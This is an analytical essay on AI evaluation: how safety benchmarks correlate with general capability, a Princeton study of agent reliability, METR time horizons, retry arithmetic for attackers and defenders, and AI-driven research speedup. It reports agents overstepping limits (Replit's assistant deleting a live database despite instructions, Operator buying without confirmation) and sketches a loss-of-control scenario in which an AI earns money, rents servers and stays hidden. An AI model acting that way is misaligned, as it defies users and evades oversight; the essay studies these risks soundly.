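| WMDP, chemistry | Less hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions repeated | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
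| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that try to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Calibration, Brier score | Confidence closer to the truth | 95.5% |
| Calibration, RMS error | Confidence closer to the actual success rate | 20.1% |

(The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU; the others are with the capabilities score.)

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. So knowledge of dangerous biology tracked general ability about as closely as one maths exam tracks another. A standard approximation puts the true correlation for biology between 74% and 94%, but it assumes that the 26 models are independent, and several come from the same developers. Even so, the correlation is far too strong to be an accident.

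Of the benchmarks in the table, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring ordinary usefulness, because customers want fewer falsehoods. Its scores correlate with general ability at 0.812, and hazardous knowledge correlates with general ability at 0.875. If all three figures come from the same models, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge must correlate with each other at 0.43 or more. Among the chat models of 2024, then, the more truthful ones tended to know more about dangerous biology, because larger models were better at both.

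The two calibration results differ because the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it assigns 70% confidence to its answer. A model that always assigns 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, because that metric measures only the gap between confidence and success rate. The Brier score adds the term p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which comes to 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better on "calibration" only because it answers more questions correctly.

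By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of knowledge follow ability and tests of propensity may not. Their ethics results fit this distinction, since more capable models were better at recognising moral norms but behaved somewhat more harmfully in text adventure games. They warn against relying on the distinction without measuring each new test.

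### Does one factor still explain the scores?

The models in that study are old now, and developers have since trained models heavily on coding and tool use. Several later studies examine whether a single factor still accounts for most of the differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses complete scores for 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, where one model can appear at several reasoning settings. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

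| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

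These percentages depend on which tests and models the researchers chose, so they aren't good evidence of a trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* has the highest figure in the table, but it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the five tests. Five different tests could have produced a much weaker factor.

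The range of models matters too, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. After adjusting for the number of parameters in each model (its adjustable connections), the average correlation fell to 0.48. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a stand-in for model size.

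Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because companies have mostly stopped publishing the size of their best models. The first factor's share of the variation the tests share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Zhu's study also bears on ordinary usefulness, because four of the 12 tests imitate paid work or customer service. Zhu had expected these might form a factor of their own, but they did not under the rule fixed before the analysis. An average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variance in the four work tests. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the average predicted better when Zhu switched to methods based on decision trees. Scores on simulated office work and academic questions mostly rise together, much as weapons knowledge and academic scores did in 2024.

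### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common factor into a running index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and it can compare models that never took the same tests as long as other models link them. Its formula is the item response curve used for school exams with one addition, a slope α for each benchmark. If C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the predicted score as

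1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A single number works fairly well because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the figure was almost as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

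Epoch AI looked for a second component and found a small one of borderline significance. Models at one end of it were good at operating computers and other tasks that involve tools, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so a developer who improves it gets better results on every task. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and every developer does all of it because customers want all the abilities. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

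This distinction matters for dangerous capabilities because in a deep world, a company could hardly build a model that was excellent at programming but hopeless at hacking. In a contingent world, it might manage this just by skipping the work that makes models good at hacking. The general index can't settle which world we are in, partly because its tests include almost nothing on cybersecurity. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to make a separate Cyber ECI.

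By that measure, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The jump was clearest in writing code to exploit known flaws. Epoch was unsure how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model and how much from extra spending on the search. A single "cyber" score would hide this difference between exploiting flaws and finding them. The seven-month lead doesn't prove that the model's hacking improved more than its other abilities, because the lead is measured against earlier hacking scores, and the model could have been ahead of the trend in everything.

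### Knowing, agreeing and doing

A more basic limit of WMDP as a measure of danger is that it tests only whether a model can recognise the right answer among four choices. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. Producing the answer without seeing the choices is harder, and carrying out a laboratory project is harder still. A model could know why a virus spreads but be unable to work out why an experiment has failed, or to run the commands that would take over a server.

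Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested some of these stages separately on 12 commercial models, using chemical and biological topics. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, resistance to an automated attacker that persisted over many turns, and how actionable the answers were when a model did comply. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every model family, but resistance improved only in some. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, far too low for a knowledge test to stand in for the other two. These figures are rough because the study covered only 12 models.

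Jin and colleagues call the whole sequence "dangerous capability", including a model's resistance to attack. Shevlane and colleagues would judge capability first and count refusals among the safeguards. The second definition makes the results easier to interpret, because it separates how much knowledge the newer models contained, which had increased, from how well their developers kept it out of the models' answers, which varied. Even the test of actionable answers covers only text, and Jin and colleagues leave long autonomous tasks and physical work out of scope.

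Two newer studies support the suspicion that propensity doesn't simply follow ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and user ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard. Wang and colleagues built a knowledge score from MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. The score correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40, and the result for the larger group doesn't establish a relation in either direction.

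Some tests of propensity also measure ability by accident. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, gives a safer score to a model that tries and fails than to one that succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst score on the science questions. The published AgentHarm score doesn't show whether the model was well behaved or too weak to do the harm.

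### Why the correlation doesn't settle separability

The WMDP result is strong evidence that hazardous knowledge and general ability are not statistically independent. A regulator who knew only a 2024 model's general score could have made a good guess at its rank on hazardous knowledge. But the result is little evidence about whether a developer could remove the hazardous knowledge and keep the general ability.

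Ren and colleagues found that training compute predicted the biology ranking slightly better than the capabilities score did (a correlation of −91.1%, though for fewer models). That fits the idea that scale raises both dangerous knowledge and general ability, but it doesn't show that one depends on the other. Testing that requires an intervention such as unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, or data filtering, which removes it from the training data.

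A general score can help decide which models to test first, but it can't replace a test of hazardous knowledge, because a particular model's hazardous knowledge might not match its general ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low index values despite being very capable in their own field. A small model trained only on virology could do badly on mathematics, law and coding, and a regulator who tested only models with high general scores would miss it.

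### Objections to the rule

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety score rises with general ability, ordinary progress will probably improve it, so safety researchers should usually work on something else. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with general capabilities.

Critics of this view object that much good safety work makes models more useful. An AI system that confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell, so research on honesty has commercial value, as does research that stops models from failing in unfamiliar situations. If safety researchers avoided every method that also improved ability, they might reject one that made models much safer and slightly more capable, and choose one that made them only slightly safer but no more capable. Defenders can reply that the rule concerns general capabilities, not commercial value, and that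 an honest model may sell better without planning or reasoning any better. This reply works for honesty in the narrow sense of reporting what the model has concluded, but not for truthfulness in general, which also requires the model to know more.

A benchmark's correlation with general ability across models of very different sizes doesn't show how a technique affects a single model. Researchers can fairly compare calibration techniques even with the Brier score if they hold the model fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think researchers stop following such norms once a score becomes popular, because the easiest way to raise it is to use a better model. They point to Google DeepMind, which reported a version of a bias test as a safety metric, although that version correlates at 77% with general ability and its creators intended it only as a comparison.

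I find the claim that progress will take care of correlated problems less convincing.

A high correlation describes how models rank, and even the top-ranked model may not be good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. For risks that must not be realised even once, they want researchers to keep adding nines. A safety problem could therefore shrink with every new model and still need dedicated work, because general progress might raise reliability to 99% long before it reaches 99.99%.

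## Reliability measured separately from ability: the Princeton study of AI agents

An agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, even with the same instructions and tools. Benchmarks that run each task once can't detect this, so six researchers at Princeton University gave 15 models the same tasks five times. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), reports that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

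Reliability is much of what makes a model useful to a company that uses it to pay invoices. Whether reliability also makes a model dangerous is less clear, and depends on whether the user can try again after a failure and how many steps in a row must succeed.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues started with agents that had seemed capable in their developers' tests but then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making have long measured reliability as well as average performance. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from those fields and turned them into 12 metrics.

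| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction | Most models already near the maximum for tool failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
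| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two | Confidence matches success noticeably better; telling successes from failures improved on one benchmark only |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

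The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. Excluding the faulty tasks mattered most for measuring predictability, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident.

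Besides the five repeated runs, the researchers tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where a model allowed it, but the outcomes still varied.

In this study, "safety" covers only the damage an agent does while attempting a legitimate task. The most common violation was charging a customer the wrong amount. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks or the agent's values, and they point out that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent could still pursue goals its user doesn't want. They also kept safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide the problem if an agent behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%.

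### How the consistency score works

Outcome consistency measures how closely the results of an agent's runs at the same task agree, whether the runs succeed or fail. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average the scores over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds (p = 1) or never succeeds (p = 0) scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) scores 0. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs (p = 0.1) scores 0.64. Two of its runs would agree 82% of the time, almost always because both had failed.

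Five runs give only a rough estimate. They can't split evenly between success and failure, so a task that the agent solves half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint. The researchers corrected it, but older quotations of their consistency results may be wrong.

The study's most striking result is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more from run to run. The formula could also explain the result, because a small model that fails a hard task every time scores 1 on it, while a better model that solves it half the time scores 0. A model that improves from never solving a task to sometimes solving it therefore gets a lower consistency score, even though few users would prefer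 the older model.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. They are conceptually independent, since a weak model can be dependable at the few things it does. But they are not statistically independent, because calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size in the study's own results.

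The researchers list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each. A language model judged the safety violations and could itself be unreliable. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

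### Would enough ability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. An owner can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but can't know which tasks to withhold if it fails on different ones each time. One could argue that reliability still needs no separate study because it will arrive as models improve, since a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks.

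Their formula shows how large such differences can be. For an agent with 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. On a fixed benchmark, then, the objection gets stronger as models improve, at least for this metric. Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, on which accuracy will again be low enough for the difference to matter.

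Robustness is a better answer to the objection, because accuracy on the original wording of the tasks doesn't measure it. An agent could complete every task as originally worded and still book the wrong flight when a customer writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning".

### Needing one success or needing no failures

Two measures show who benefits from reliability. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

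pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With 30 attempts, the two measures are far apart.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 30 | 30 successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 1 in 10^30 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | About 1 in a billion |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 4% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 97% |

The right-hand column matters to an airline that leaves an agent to process 30 refunds unattended. An attacker who can discard failed attempts can use even an erratic agent, so only the middle column matters to them. If developers raise the success rate from 90% to 99%, the airline's chance of getting all 30 refunds right goes from 4% to 74%, while the attacker only saves a little time.

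This is a difference between tasks, and it doesn't always separate honest users from criminals. A programmer with good automatic tests can also throw away the failures. Rabanser and colleagues think that people widely adopted coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the suggestions before they take effect. But a fraudster with only one chance to deceive a bank clerk needs the call to work.

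For someone who can retry, inconsistency may even be an advantage. Here are two invented agents with the same accuracy.

| | Solves the same 60% of tasks every time | Solves each task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| All five attempts at a random task succeed | 60% | 8% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 60% | 99% |

The Princeton researchers would call the first agent more reliable, and most businesses would prefer it. The second agent can solve nearly anything in the set for a user who can recognise a correct answer, so a low reliability score is no evidence that a model is safe.

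### When retrying doesn't help

The 96% figure assumes independent attempts, but real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent's 10% success rate comes from always breaking into one server in ten and never breaking into the other nine. Thirty attempts on a randomly chosen server would then have the same 10% chance of success as a single attempt.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a pattern between these extremes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed are beyond it, retries could not raise its success rate on this group much above two thirds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task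 hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

This correlation protects a particular victim better than it protects everyone, because a thief who doesn't care whose money they steal can try another server.

Failures also matter more when someone notices them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and defenders detect one failure in five and then shut the attacker out permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + (1 − p)d), or about 36%, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that defenders detect a failure. If they detect every failure, the attacker effectively gets one try.

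Retrying also does little for someone who can't recognise success. Thirty designs for a chemical process, only one of which works, may be worthless to a person with no laboratory to test them in. If 10% of answers are right, even a check that accepts every right answer and only 10% of the wrong ones leaves 47% of the accepted answers wrong. An agent that could tell its own successes from its failures would help, so that part of predictability is valuable to an attacker as well as to an office worker.

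Some legitimate work has the same difficulty. METR recently asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can't score such designs, so a researcher who asked for thirty would have to read all thirty.

### Long plans need reliability

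The discussion so far suggests that reliability mostly helps legitimate users, but it also matters for harms that require many steps to go right in a row, which an unreliable agent is unlikely to cause. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each must succeed at the first attempt. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, which is too rare to be much use even to a patient attacker. At 99% per step, the plan succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

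A customer might notice the improvement in reliability from 99% to 99.9% only as fewer failed bookings, but the same improvement could make a long autonomous attack likely to succeed. Reliability is particularly relevant to loss of control, which would require an AI system to combine several capabilities over long periods, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. A system that had to earn money, rent servers and stay hidden for months would have many chances to make a mistake that exposed it.

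The calculation is too pessimistic about agents that can recover from mistakes, because retries can also make up for poor reliability within a plan. If an agent can check each step and try it up to three times, and the tries are independent, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99.9%. The 100-step plan then works about 90% of the time with the same underlying model.

An agent can't retry a step it can't take back, such as sending a message that makes an administrator suspicious. Suppose ten of a plan's 100 steps are irreversible and succeed 90% of the time, while the agent can retry the other 90. The plan then has a 32% chance of success. If developers improve only those ten steps to 99%, the chance rises to 83%. Reliability adds most to the danger at steps like these, and an agent's record on refunds and web searches is only indirect evidence of how it would perform on them.

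### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent becomes likely to fail. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a set drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run the agent on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a human would.

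The horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

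The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which is a bit less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, the same ratios would put its 80% horizon between about 7 and 10 hours.

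These numbers are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

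Critics' more serious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside those companies. Naam estimated that the 80% horizons on those tasks were about 16 and 9 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

The 80% threshold may exaggerate this gap, because it is very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam discusses in a reply to critics. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%, and even an excellent one would have no 80% horizon. Still, the gap is large enough that METR's horizons shouldn't be used to predict how much office work an agent can do unattended.

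### Ord's half-life

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, though much useful work requires that level of reliability. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A simple model would make it possible to calculate the figure instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

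success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and T is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One possible explanation is that tasks are chains of smaller tasks, that failure at any of them is fatal, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

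Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p as T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 35 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that agent's 99% horizon would take about six doublings, or 22 months, to reach 40 hours.

At first the constant-failure-rate model seemed to fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Ord judged this by eye and called for a formal test. The model didn't fit the results for human testers, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. It would give them a 6% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

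It fits the agents less well than it first appeared, too. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower κ means the failure rate falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The two models differ little at 80% but greatly at 99%, as this calculation for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours shows.

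| Required success rate | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon was 25% of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% for GPT-5. The constant-rate model predicts 32%, and the Weibull curve predicts 15%. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but implies a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", so the constant-rate model's figure of 1/69 for the ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is best treated as a simple model's prediction, not a measurement.

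If the Weibull curve is right, agents would be worse at short everyday tasks than Ord first thought, and better at very long ones. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 0.1% chance of success and the Weibull curve gives 6%. With 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 3% under the first model and 86% under the second, so it would be riskier to rely on long plans failing.

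But the failure rate may not fall during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The average success rate is 28% at four hours. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would drop to 8% at eight hours, but it drops only to 13%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Such a curve can rule out a constant rate only if it is steep enough, and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 is not steep enough.

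The two explanations have different consequences for an attacker. If the very long tasks that agents complete are the easy ones, then 30 attempts at a hard one will mostly fail together, and the 86% figure is far too high. Repeated runs provide some evidence for this explanation. If the failure rate within each task fell with κ = 0.6, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row would be about ten times shorter than for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

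Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these models, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments on two openly available language models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short test may therefore do worse on the same steps in a 100-step plan.

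## Self-improvement: coding help compared with faster AI research

Building a new AI model is also a long task, and agents already do part of it. A model that writes code well is useful to almost any company that makes software. At an AI company, the same skill may also help produce a better model, which could then help more with the next one. OpenAI is concerned that this could speed up progress until people can no longer keep track of it. But a model can be an excellent programming assistant and still speed up AI research very little, because writing code is only part of the work.

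### From writing code to training a successor

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model loses track of long documents. They choose an experiment, such as training two small models on different mixtures of text. Someone writes the code, and the experiment runs on specialised chips for hours or weeks. The researcher then decides whether the difference between the two models' scores is real or due to chance, and what to try next. If a change keeps working as the models get larger, the researcher's company uses it to train its next big model.

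*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research into implementation and research taste. Implementation is writing code, debugging and running experiments. Research taste is deciding which problems and experiments are worth the effort and what the results show. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure taste, separates the strategic skill of choosing a good problem from the tactical skills of designing experiments and analysing results.

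Coding help contributes to self-improvement only when it leads to a better model. When an airline uses a model to repair its booking software, the airline saves money, but the next model is no better for it. The same is true when an AI company's agents improve its billing system. Progress becomes self-reinforcing only if the company uses the new model for AI research and that model is better at the research than the one that helped build it.

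AI help can raise research productivity once, or the gains can compound if each generation of models speeds up research further. In an invented example, one generation takes 12 months to develop, and AI help then makes research 1.6 times faster. If the speed stays there, every later generation takes 7.5 months. If each generation instead multiplies the speed by 1.6 again, the next three take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.9 months, and even an infinite series of generations would take only 32 months in total. No real company could keep this up, because training a model takes some time however fast the researchers work.

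Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each generation needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, the extra work cancels the gain in research speed, and every generation still takes 12 months. Progress therefore accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the amount of research each generation needs.

### What ten times faster coding is worth

Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, and the coding now takes 4% of the original time, so the project takes 64% as long. Research is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times faster. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

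speedup = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of time spent on coding | Coding ten times faster | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If coding takes 40% of a project's time, a perfect programmer who worked instantly would speed up the project barely more than one who coded ten times faster. Helping with a second kind of work would do more. If waiting for experiments takes another 30% of the time, and thinking and everything else take the remaining 30%, better-chosen experiments that reached the same result in half the computing time would raise the project's overall speedup from about 1.6 times to about 2.

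Faster researchers don't speed up the models' progress by the same factor either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two reasons, based on a simple economic model. First, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter about equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the labour speedup. Second, progress comes both from better methods and from companies training each model with more computing power. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that they normally account for between half and two thirds of progress.

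By the same calculation, if a tool makes coding ten times faster, researchers work 1.56 times faster. Methods then improve 1.25 times as fast as before (the square root of 1.56), and overall progress is between 12% and 17% faster. Such a tool would be very useful to programmers, but under these assumptions a regulator might have trouble detecting its effect on the pace of AI progress.

### Eight times as much code

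The gains look larger when measured by code output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the company's shared programs) eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes it plausible that individual researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive. Kwa said this was a personal view and that others at METR disagree.

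The objection is to the fixed shares in the bottleneck calculation. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and that every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could do at most twice as much research, and so would write at most twice as much code. So if they write eight times as much, either they are using code to replace some of the other work, for instance by running ten variations instead of carefully choosing one, or much of the extra code isn't contributing to research.

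The two explanations imply very different speedups. If code and other work can substitute for each other to a moderate degree and matter equally, eight times as much code makes a researcher about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. One reply to Kwa described a less favorable case, in which the commenter's team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Measuring code output doesn't show which case applies, because a company that builds eight mediocre features instead of one also merges a lot of code.

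Experiments with programmers measure time saved more directly. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR published new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up, but it no longer considered the trial method reliable. Such a trial requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and if those who benefit most refuse to take part, the measured benefit will be too small.

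The first trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, though it is still a useful warning against judging productivity by popularity. Neither trial measured AI research as a whole. Even with a precise estimate of how much faster programmers had become, researchers would need the calculation above to estimate how quickly the next model would be developed.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic put their thresholds

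OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement nearly describes a very useful assistant. A model reaches it if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires strong security for the model. It explains that AI research may begin to accelerate at this level, and that it wants its investments in safety research and security well under way before models reach the Critical level.

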